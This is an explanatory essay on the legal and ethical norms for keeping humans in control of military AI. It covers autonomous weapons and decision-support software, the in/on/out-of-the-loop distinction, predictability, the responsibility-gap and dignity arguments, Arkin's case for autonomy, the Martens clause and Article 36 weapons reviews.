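# Legal and ethical norms for keeping humans in control of military AI

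## What human control means and how norms make conduct predictable

Human control of military artificial intelligence (AI) means that responsible people can anticipate, limit and stop what a system does. The issue arises with weapons that find and strike targets by themselves, software that advises commanders, and software in the networks that warn of nuclear attack. Governments, armed forces and companies try to keep this control through norms, which are shared standards of conduct. A norm may be a treaty article, a contract clause, a political declaration, or a practice that armed forces follow and expect others to follow.

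These norms serve two groups. Commanders need to know how their own system will behave where they use it. Rival governments need to know what a state and its machines will do, especially in a crisis, when they have little time to ask. A rule that helps commanders predict their system's behavior may not help rivals do so.

### Three uses of AI in war and deterrence

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, then flies into it and explodes. The Harpy is designed to destroy air defences by homing in on their radar signals. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), which catalogues 24 loitering munitions,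 notes that many observers class the Harpy as autonomous, though it remains unclear whether any armed force has used it in its autonomous mode.

A system can have different degrees of autonomy in different functions. A drone, for example, may follow a route by itself while its crew makes every decision about firing. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals. It distinguishes autonomy from intelligence, the ability to work out the best course of action. People choose how much freedom to give a system, and even a very capable one can have almost none.

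A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action, which a person then approves or rejects. For example, a program might mark vehicles in drone video as probable threats for an analyst to check. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses a similar tool to show how much it matters where an armed force installs it. When the program only flags objects, nothing further happens until a person acts, so that person has a chance to catch a mistake. The person loses that chance if the same software is installed in a weapon that engages whatever it flags.

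AI in nuclear command means software in the warning, communication and planning systems that support a decision to use nuclear weapons. For example, a program might sort satellite and radar data for signs of a missile launch and alert the officers on duty. The program does not select targets or fire weapons, so it is formally a kind of decision support. It differs from other decision support in the consequences of an error. A false alarm could reach a head of government who has minutes to respond, and a rival country has as much reason to worry about that as the country that owns the system.

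### In, on and out of the loop

Military and diplomatic discussions usually classify systems by the person's place in a "loop" that runs from finding a target to striking it. Bode and Watts use five levels of human control taken from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. A person is in the loop if they deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack, often by looking at it, or if they choose from a list of targets the system has drawn up. They are on the loop if they approve an attack on a target the system has identified, or if they have a limited time to veto one. They are out of the loop if the system selects targets that match a stored profile and attacks them with no direct human involvement.

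The scheme is a convenient shorthand, but people apply it inconsistently. Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as "human in the loop", meaning that an operator authorises strikes on targets the system has designated and can call a strike off. On the five levels above, that kind of approval puts the operator *on* the loop. A buyer, a diplomat and an engineer can therefore use the same phrase for different arrangements.

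Even a consistent label would describe only the person's position in the loop. Two operators who approve strikes could hold the same position, though one has watched a compound for an hour and knows which family lives next door, while the other sees a coloured box on a screen and has ten seconds. Bode and Watts have this sort of difference in mind when they argue that sensor-based targeting can leave human control "more nominal than meaningful". They acknowledge that their open sources reveal little about what operators actually see and do. Nobody outside the armed forces can observe the operators, so the claim that control has already declined rests on the design and reported use of the weapons.

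The idea of a loop also focuses attention on a single moment, the attack. Spazian and colleagues summarise UNIDIR's work as describing control exercised through a chain of political leaders, developers, commanders and operators, with many of the important choices made long before an attack. These choices include where the weapon may search, how long it may fly and what kinds of object it may strike. An out-of-the-loop weapon that can search only a small patch of empty sea for ten minutes may leave less to chance than an in-the-loop weapon over a crowded city.

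Most states and campaigners therefore want a stronger standard, meaningful human control, which would require substantive human control over each use of force. Diplomats in Geneva are still arguing over how to word it. In a November 2014 note, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported UNIDIR's early judgement that the phrase offers an approach to the discussion but does not solve the technical, legal and moral questions. That still seems right, because the phrase identifies what the requirement for a human in the loop leaves out but provides no way to measure it.

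### What losing control means

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition focuses on what people are able to do, whereas in public debate people tend to picture loss of control as a machine escaping its makers.

Chin and colleagues give four conditions for control. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an air-defence battery and spare the town beside it. First, she must be able to set that goal and change it if the battery moves. Second, her forces need a working cycle of sensing, decision and intervention. Third, they need enough force, reach and time to deal with whatever obstacles arise, which the paper calls requisite variety. Fourth, the parts of the system must work toward the same goal. A drone whose designers rewarded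 it for the number of vehicles destroyed may work against a commander who wants to spare the town. If any of these conditions fails, the commander loses some control, even if no machine gains it.

This definition covers more than the ability to anticipate, limit and stop a system. A commander might be able to halt every drone under her command and still fail to get what she wants. The wider definition shows why a stop button, which many proposals rely heavily on, addresses only part of the problem. Four kinds of failure matter most in war and deterrence.

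*Unintended engagement* happens when a weapon strikes something its user did not mean to strike. The weapon compares sensor data with a target profile, a pattern that its designers take to represent a target such as an enemy tank, but other things can fit the pattern. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives the example of an infrared sensor whose software mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for people. Soldiers would know to look for that error if testers had seen it, but otherwise they would have no reason to doubt the system until after the attack.

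*Effects beyond the mission* can occur even when a weapon matches its target correctly. The target may be legitimate but in the wrong place, or the strike may come at a time when the commander would have held fire. The farther a munition can travel and the longer it can wait, the more such cases are possible. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions, within one system or between several in a swarm, can also produce feedback loops that nobody designed. The more steps there are between an order and its effect, the weaker the link between what the commander intended and what happened.

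*Escalation faster than people can follow* can happen without a malfunction. Suppose two states patrol a disputed strait with armed drones set to return fire. One shot could start an exchange that ends before either government hears of it, with every drone working as designed. Chin and colleagues observe that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. Here the crews may have kept control of their drones while the governments lost control over whether their states were fighting.

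*Approval without judgement* occurs when a person approves a target without exercising the judgement they were there to provide. An operator who cannot see why the software chose a target, and who has often found it right before, may confirm its choice out of habit (automation bias). *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* treats the human step as an opportunity to prevent the consequences of an opaque system's mistakes, while UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016) concludes that teams of people and machines would not, on their own, be enough to prevent unintended harm. Both can be true, because whether anyone can take the opportunity depends on time, information and some reason to doubt the software.

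### Predictable to whom?

In all four failures, somebody could not foresee what a system would do. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a UNIDIR study on which Bode and Watts draw, examines this problem from the perspective of the people who build, test and use military AI. Holland Michel uses "predictability" to mean the extent to which people can anticipate a system's outputs or effects. He pairs it with understandability: the system should do what people expect, and for reasons they can follow.

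The predictability of a military AI system has a technical side and an operational side. Technical predictability is whether the system performs a task as accurately and consistently as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability is whether the people in charge can foresee what that performance will lead to in a given place and against a given enemy. Predictability therefore depends on the users and the surroundings as well as the machine, and Spazian and colleagues stress that it is not fixed and that engineers cannot measure it in the same way everywhere. The same weapon may have high operational predictability when a trained crew uses it in open desert, but low predictability when a new crew uses it in a city.

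A system that scores well in tests can still fail in ways its commander cannot predict. Suppose a recognition program gets one object in a hundred wrong. Over a thousand objects, its commander should expect about ten mistakes, but she cannot say which objects they will be, or whether they will be trees or people. The error rate itself holds only if the battlefield resembles the test range. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, pursued this last point and argued that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that cannot be foreseen in detail. A commander therefore cannot anticipate the particular failure, but because she knows that all such systems fail, she can hardly claim that the harm surprised her.

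Machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data, makes the difficulty worse. Holland Michel worries about systems that keep adjusting themselves during a mission, because they may acquire behaviour that nobody has tested. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) claims more broadly that weapons adapt in unforeseen ways through "grokking". Machine learning researchers use that word for a change during training, when a model that has only memorised its examples begins, quite late, to generalise from them. It is therefore poor evidence that a finished weapon will change in the field. If its makers freeze the software before deployment, the weapon does not learn in the field, but it can still surprise its users in conditions that the training data did not cover.

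Predictability is also different from lawfulness. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* assumes for the sake of argument that a weapon can comply with the law of war under most conditions, then asks how much damage it could do when it fails. A safety engineer may worry about rare failures in a weapon whose ordinary performance satisfies a lawyer. How much predictability is enough for either of them is an open question. *Mystery Machines*, UNIDIR's announcement of Holland Michel's 2020 study, said it was unclear how anyone could measure or enforce a threshold.

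Strategic predictability is how well *other* states can anticipate what a state and its systems will do. A high degree of one kind of predictability does not guarantee the other. For example, a navy may have tested its ships' automatic defences for years, so its officers know what the system will fire on and at what distance. The navy keeps those settings secret because an enemy who knew them could build decoys or stay just beyond the firing distance. But the secrecy also means that a foreign captain who approaches one of these ships in a tense week doesn't know how close is too close, and is more likely to cross the limit by accident.

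In the reverse case, a state might announce that its drones will attack any vessel with a military radar inside a marked zone. Foreign navies would then know exactly what to avoid, but the state's own commander may still be unable to say what the drones will hit, since a fishing boat with a second-hand military radar would match the profile.

Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, suggest that states that keep their military AI doctrine secret could publish a short unclassified summary to build trust. A state could say, for example, that no system of a given type fires without an order, while withholding ranges and sensor settings. But a rival might not believe it.

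### Obligation, precision and delegation

Blanchard and Goussac (2025) interviewed government representatives from every UN regional group for *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They found that states weigh a much wider range of options than they admit in the debate, where diplomats often talk as if the only choice were a treaty or nothing. A scheme from international relations helps to sort these options. In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) describe any international rule on three scales that can vary independently.

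Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. It ranges from unconditional duties to texts whose authors expressly deny any intention to create law. Many treaties fall somewhat short of unconditional duty. Most arms control agreements, for example, let a party withdraw if the party itself decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

Precision is the degree to which a rule makes clear what it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, while "do not drive recklessly" leaves a court to decide what counts as reckless. Vagueness is a bigger problem between states than within them, because there is seldom a court, and the state whose conduct is in question usually interprets the rule for itself. But a precise rule is not necessarily stricter than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues point out that "drive slowly"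 may produce slower driving than a limit of 55 if most drivers would otherwise do 50.

Delegation is the degree to which states let third parties interpret a rule, settle disputes about it or carry it out. It is high when a court has binding powers, moderate when a body monitors and publishes its findings, and low when states rely purely on political bargaining.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
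|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty: US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Directive: the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons | High inside the department; none towards other states | High on procedure, low on how much human judgement is enough | Low |
| Declaration: the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 | Low | High | Low |

Abbott and colleagues coded the treaties and the Helsinki Final Act, a declaration on European security, reducing each scale to high or low for their table. In their text, they call the Helsinki document only moderately precise. They designed the scales for rules between states, so the placement of the directive is an inference. A directive binds officials in a chain of command, often more tightly than a treaty binds a government, but a foreign state has no claim under it. The department also applies and interprets its own rule. According to Persi Paoli and Afina,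 the current version calls for rigorous verification of hardware and software and for realistic testing. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that under the version then in force, a senior official could waive the testing requirements, but not the legal review, in an urgent military need.

Adding the three scales into one score would be a mistake. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision, a mark of strong legalization, may also be a sign of weak delegation, because a very detailed rule leaves a third party little to decide. High scores on all three scales also don't prove that anyone obeys the rule. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask whether legalization improves it.

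The scales show which audience a rule can serve. A precise testing requirement inside one ministry may greatly improve operational predictability, because it obliges people to find out how a system behaves before a commander relies on it. But a rival who sees neither the tests nor the waivers learns little. A rival can learn from a precise rule what conduct to expect, but whether there are grounds to expect it depends partly on obligation and delegation.

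### What a pledge tells a rival

A small calculation with illustrative figures shows how much a state can learn from a rival's signature on a pledge. Suppose a government has no view on whether its neighbour is restrained, meaning that it keeps a person in charge of every strike, and so puts the probability at 0.5. The neighbour then signs a pledge to keep people in charge. Restrained states sign such pledges with probability 0.9, and unrestrained states sign with probability 0.8 because they like the good publicity and expect no one to check.

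The probability that a state which signs is restrained is the share of restrained signers among all signers:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.53

The signature has raised the government's belief that the state is restrained only slightly, from 0.50 to about 0.53. A refusal would have changed it more, lowering it to about 0.33, because only 10% of restrained states refuse, compared with 20% of unrestrained ones. Even if all restrained states signed, a signature would raise the belief only to about 0.56.

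Now suppose that the pledge comes with checks, such as visits or records open to an outside body, which an unrestrained state would find hard to pass. Such states now sign with probability 0.2:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The wording of the pledge is the same in both cases. The whole gain comes from the unrestrained states that stayed away.

The checks must burden those states more than the others, which is difficult with military software because a restrained navy also has settings to protect. If inspection deterred restrained states until they too signed with probability 0.2, the figure would drop back to 0.5 and the rival would learn nothing from a signature. If half of the restrained states still signed, the figure would be about 0.71.

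A pledge can also be useful by changing the state that signs it. Officers may train to it, and Abbott and colleagues note that even declarations with no legal force can, over time, shape what states do and what they expect of each other. These effects take years, but a pledge gives rivals evidence of how restrained a state is today only if it is harder for an unrestrained state to make than for a restrained one.

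## Moral arguments for human control

States that promise to keep people in control of force usually appeal to the moral claim that a person should make any decision to kill. Philosophers have defended this claim on different grounds, and these differences matter for policy. Better engineering might resolve the objection that machines are unpredictable, but not the objection that killing by machine is wrong in itself.

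### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when an AI makes the decision.

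He starts from the premise that a just war requires someone to be answerable for each death. He argues that an army owes its enemies at least that much respect, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who made the decision and why. He then considers each party that might be answerable.

Programmers deserve blame if they were careless. But if they warned buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyers took on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its makers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

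Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that a shell may land off target and is responsible if one does. Sparrow agrees that this works for existing weapons. He thinks holding the officer responsible becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its targets, because the officer's orders then influence what happens but don't determine it.

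Sparrow argues that the machine cannot fairly take the blame either. Blaming something makes sense only if people can punish it, and punishment requires suffering that would trouble them if the machine turned out to be innocent. No foreseeable weapon can suffer in that way. He concludes that nobody could fairly take the blame, and that using such weapons would therefore be unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, who act independently enough to escape their commanders' control but cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

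Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only if a machine chooses in some fuller sense than being unpredictable, a sense he says must remain "somewhat mysterious". People often summarise his argument as one about unpredictability, but he concedes that if a weapon's autonomy means only that nobody can always predict it, the comparison with artillery may be close enough. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects the argument as resting on an incoherent idea. If software only does what people built and trained it to do, those people are responsible for what it does, but if it makes decisions as a person does, it is hard to see why it should not be responsible for them itself. Child soldiers suggest that there is some middle ground, but a child is far more autonomous than any existing weapon.

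*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) uses the example of a drunk driver to show how responsibility can trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian cannot plead that he had lost control of the car by then, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a commander who launches a weapon she knows she cannot predict is blameworthy for the risk she imposed on others, whatever the weapon then does.

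This answer is convincing when the commander knew about the risk or should have known. It is weaker when the risk was small and she took every reasonable care. Take a munition with a 1% chance of striking something it should have spared. An officer who launches one after careful checks may have done nothing wrong, even if it hits an ambulance. But a defence ministry that plans to launch 200 of them should expect about two such strikes, and if the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is:

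1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The ministry cannot call that bad luck. Somebody is answerable after all, but only for the decision to buy and use a type of weapon. That may not satisfy a relative who wants to know why this person died.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would avoid the unfairness to the officer, since the person who takes the blame has volunteered. But it would not make the machines easier to predict or stop, and a general who accepts responsibility for a thousand drones may know very little about any of them.

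### The dignity argument

Another objection is that autonomous weapons wrong the people they kill, even enemy soldiers whom a human could lawfully have shot. On this view, deliberate killing is justified only if someone has weighed the reasons for and against taking a life, which requires some grasp of what it means to kill a person. A machine that compares sensor readings with a stored pattern has no such grasp. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, made this argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013, and the philosopher Peter Asaro had made a similar one a year earlier.

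One objection to the dignity argument is that artillery shells and mines do not understand what killing is either. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow developed a version of the argument in which autonomous weapons fail to show respect for enemy combatants, or actively show disrespect. A 2016 reply, also titled *Robots and Respect*, argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory.

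Mines are a poor example for the critics, because someone who believes the dignity argument can agree that mines are wrong too. Sparrow had already condemned anti-personnel mines in 2007 because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill, and since the 1990s most states have accepted a treaty that bans them.

Artillery is a harder counterexample to answer, because almost nobody wants to ban it. The best reply is that the person who fires must be the one who understands what killing means. A gunner who shells a trench may not know who is in it, but he or his commander has decided to attack the people in that trench at that hour. The user of an autonomous weapon has decided less. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the user cannot determine in advance who or what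 the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

The reply saves the argument but makes it a question of degree. A munition that searches one trench for two minutes is morally close to the shell. The US Air Force's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, which Sparrow describes as designed to search 33 square miles, is much further from it. On this reading, the dignity argument now counts only against autonomous weapons whose users have decided too little about whom they are attacking, and it sets no threshold for how much they must decide.

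### The case for autonomy

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, reached the opposite conclusion by asking whether soldiers or machines would do less harm. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he argued that machines might comply with the law of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear or anger, or because they shoot first to save themselves. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each intended strike against coded rules and block any that broke them. If such machines committed fewer violations than soldiers, refusing to use them would lead to more innocent deaths.

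The reasoning is sound if the factual premise is true. Anyone who still insisted on a human decision would have to say that having one justifies some avoidable deaths.

The evidence for the premise is thin, though. A fair test would compare violations by soldiers and by machines on similar missions. According to the ICRC, armed forces have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually in places without civilians. A good record there is weak evidence that a machine can tell a farmer from a fighter in a village. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that it would also have to tell ordinary civilians from civilians who seem to have joined an armed resistance, on a battlefield that keeps changing.

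Arkin's comparison also omits the option of fitting the governor to a weapon that a soldier fires, so that the software could block a shot but never start one. That might prevent some of the crimes that worry him while leaving the decision to kill with the soldier. An advocate of autonomy would have to show that an autonomous weapon does more good than this arrangement.

A machine that broke the law less often than soldiers do could still cause more harm if armies used it more. Suppose soldiers carry out 100 attacks and 10% are unlawful. A robot cuts the rate to 5%, but the government orders 300 attacks because no soldiers are at risk. Unlawful attacks rise from 10 to 15. The concern is reasonable because, as Sparrow notes, armed forces want uncrewed systems partly to avoid politically unacceptable casualties. However, it applies equally to remotely piloted drones, and more attacks might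 shorten a war. The example shows only that a lower rate of violations does not guarantee less harm.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to define the control needed for someone to remain responsible. They adapt a theory of free will in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Their version sets two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

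The first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must also be set up so that it would still respond correctly if the facts were different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it relied on snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

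The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

A commander might launch a radar-homing Harpy in its autonomous mode against an enemy air-defence battery. If the battery's radar moves half a mile and keeps transmitting, the Harpy can still find it, as she would want. But if the enemy parks the radar beside a hospital, or the crew surrenders with the radar still running, the signal stays the same even though her reasons have changed. In both cases the Harpy fails the tracking condition, however accurately it hits radars.

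She can correct some of this without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that designers can also change a system's surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. Similarly, she can give the Harpy a small search area with no hospitals in it, and keep its flight short enough that her information is still accurate when it strikes.

Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. The Harpy's engineers may know exactly which signals confuse it but assume that the commander will use it only where that does not matter. The commander may accept full responsibility but, for lack of training, wrongly believe that the munition can recognise a hospital. The condition fails because nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. A briefing from the engineers could give the commander the missing knowledge.

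The account explains why having a person click to approve an attack is not enough for human control. Under this account, such approval is not always necessary either. Asaro disagrees, and wants a human operator to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) is one of several later attempts to make the framework easier for designers to apply. It remains unsettled whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them.

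Meaningful control in this sense does not guarantee decent conduct. A commander who knows that a munition cannot spare civilians, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, meets both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because the commander would clearly be culpable. The account also does little for strategic predictability, because a munition that perfectly tracks its commander's reasons will still surprise a rival who does not know them.

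### From arguments to policies

The arguments support different rules, and a government can consistently accept one rule without the others.

| Argument | Rule it best supports | What it would still permit |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | A ban on systems too unpredictable for anyone to answer for | A predictable weapon that targets people |
| Dignity | A ban on weapons that target people | Weapons that target objects |
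| Arkin's argument | Rules of use, with proof that the machine outperforms soldiers | Any weapon that passes the test |
| Tracking and tracing | Rules of use on place, time and training, and a ban where nobody understands the system | Autonomous attacks within those limits |

The ICRC wants all three kinds of rule. Its position paper proposes banning autonomous weapons that users cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those that target people. It would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and the presence of civilians, and require effective human supervision. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty wording for the ban on targeting people, which would cover any weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". It would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature,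 such as tanks and warships. This would rule out targets such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day, which may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it.

The grounds for banning autonomous weapons that target people have varied. The ICRC (2022) cited "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" alongside the legal rules that protect civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight. In its 2026 working paper, the ICRC argues mainly from risk. It finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians, or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A machine that recognised surrender as well as a good soldier does would weaken this argument, but not the argument from dignity.

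The risk of mistakes also explains better than dignity why the line should fall between targeting people and targeting objects. A weapon that attacks tanks kills their crews, whose lives are given no more consideration than those of an anti-personnel weapon's victims. A defender of dignity can reply that the weapon's target profile describes a vehicle, so nobody has reduced a human being to a pattern, but that distinction does little for the crew. Mistakes, however, are less likely with tanks, because a tank is less likely than a person to be a protected target when the weapon strikes.

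In November 2026 the states party to the CCW, the convention under which the Geneva talks are held, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and repeated its call for both bans. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, took the same cause to the UN Security Council. The ICRC (2026) published her statement under a title saying that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control.

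The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, goes further and wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons, citing both responsibility and dignity. In his message for World Peace Day on 1 January 2026, Pope Leo XIV said that leaders increasingly "shirk responsibility" as they delegate decisions about life and death to machines, according to Channels TV's *Pope Warns Over Use Of AI In Military* (2025). The philosophers saw the responsibility gap as an unwelcome side effect, but the pope suspects that some leaders find it convenient. His first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, followed in May and demands that lethal decisions stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

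In late October, Pope Leo XIV asked the states about to meet in Geneva for concrete steps towards a ban. El Diario de Sonora's *El papa León XIV insta a prohibir las armas autónomas letales* (2026) reports that he also opposed giving AI systems legal personality, because it could hide human responsibility and leave injured people facing a faceless entity. In the same address, according to UA.News' *Pope Leo XIV urges human control over AI weapons and borders*, he warned that a person on a target list could become a mere data entry. The same concern applies to decision-support software, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not remove and which can draw up such a list even when a human approves every strike.

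### The Martens clause

Moral arguments can enter the law of war directly through the Martens clause, which the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, people remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience in cases that the treaties do not cover. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 repeat the idea in their articles on withdrawal, so a state that leaves a convention is still bound by these principles.

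Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On the narrowest reading, it only stops a state from arguing that anything the treaties don't mention is allowed. On a broader reading, vague rules should be interpreted in light of humanity and public conscience. On the widest, a weapon could be unlawful because it offends humanity or public conscience. An autonomous weapon would be illegal today on dignity grounds only under something close to the widest reading. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice praised the clause as an effective way to deal with fast-changing military technology, but it did not conclude that those weapons were unlawful in every circumstance.

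Public conscience is also hard to measure. A News quotes the ICRC as saying that 163 states backed an October 2026 UN committee resolution calling for negotiations, and Human Rights Watch mentions a joint appeal by Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups in 2023. Both are evidence of widespread unease, but a government may vote for talks because it fears a better-armed neighbour, without believing that killing by machine is wrong in itself.

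The Martens clause is too vague for a commander to determine where a munition may fly or for how long, or for a rival to predict what the commander will do. Negotiators in Geneva have taken ethical considerations out of their draft. In its position paper, the ICRC sets aside both ethics and the Martens clause and argues from the detailed rules on weapons and attacks that already bind commanders.

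## The existing law of war and weapons reviews

The law of war regulates attacks with any weapon, but apart from the treaties on mines, it has no article on autonomous weapons and none that requires human control. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. Its central rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions. The ICRC regards these rules as customary law, which also binds states that never joined the Protocol.

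### What a commander must know before launch

The user of an autonomous weapon must apply these rules in advance to targets she has not seen, whereas a soldier who fires a guided missile can apply them to a target he has chosen. The ICRC considers that the attack begins when the user activates the weapon, so she must be satisfied at that point that every strike it could make, anywhere in its search area and at any time before it shuts down, would be lawful. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. The ICRC supports its view by citing a treaty on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine.

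*Distinction* forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. To comply, the commander has to know the weapon's target profile, what else in the area could match it, and how its sensors perform at night, in bad weather and against decoys. The ICRC observes that a weapon that recognises the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one built to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may hit the same kind of truck carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if the commander launches it without knowing what else could set the weapon off.

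Soldiers who surrender are also protected, but states do not agree on what surrender looks like. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. The programmer of an autonomous weapon would have to choose a meaning beforehand, whereas a soldier can wait to see what the other side does next.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The commander therefore has to know the warhead's effects, how many strikes the weapon can make, and who is likely to be near each possible target. Suppose a munition will strike one of four radars, each equally likely. Three stand in empty fields, and the fourth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would probably kill ten people. The average is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 deaths,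 which the commander might consider acceptable for a radar. But on the ICRC's reading, every possible strike must be lawful, so she cannot rely on the average. If ten deaths would be excessive, she must keep the munition away from the fourth radar. A lawyer who disagrees could argue that the rule concerns the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause, and that the expected harm is 2.5 deaths.

States also disagree about how to measure the military advantage. Several want to assess it for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this when the strikes belong together, such as when several munitions destroy the radars of one air-defence system. A commander who sends out a munition to hit whatever tanks it finds would have to justify each strike separately.

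The rule of *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The commander must know whether she can watch the weapon and stop it, what it will do if the radio link fails, and what else she could use. The ICRC argues that if a weapon with an operator could carry out the attack and allow someone to intervene, the rule may oblige her to choose it. But "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so enemy jamming that cuts off remotely piloted drones would weaken the case against using an autonomous weapon.

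These duties imply some human judgement. Several of the Protocol's precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a sensor cannot measure whether ten deaths are excessive. In 2019 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons in Geneva, concluded by consensus that human judgement is essential to using these weapons lawfully.

However, the implied duty is weaker than meaningful human control. Somebody must assess the possible strikes before launch, but none of the three rules requires a person to approve each strike as it happens. In *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) note that people often take "control" to mean operating the weapon directly. "Judgement" covers the wider process, from design choices to orders about when and where to use force. As the expert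 group finished its report in September 2026, Türkiye's delegate said that references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations.

### A weapons review, step by step

A commander can seldom find out for herself how a weapon's classifier behaves in fog, so she depends on people who studied the weapon earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to study any new weapon, means or method of warfare and determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances.

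The Article 36 duty to conduct a legal review arises as soon as a state studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that "means" include equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He includes Lavender and Gospel, Israeli programs that picked out people and buildings in Gaza as possible targets, which human analysts then checked. He excludes software that only helps a pilot navigate. A "method" is a general way of using weapons, such as sending drones in swarms. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so decision-support software like Lavender and Gospel might escape legal review there.

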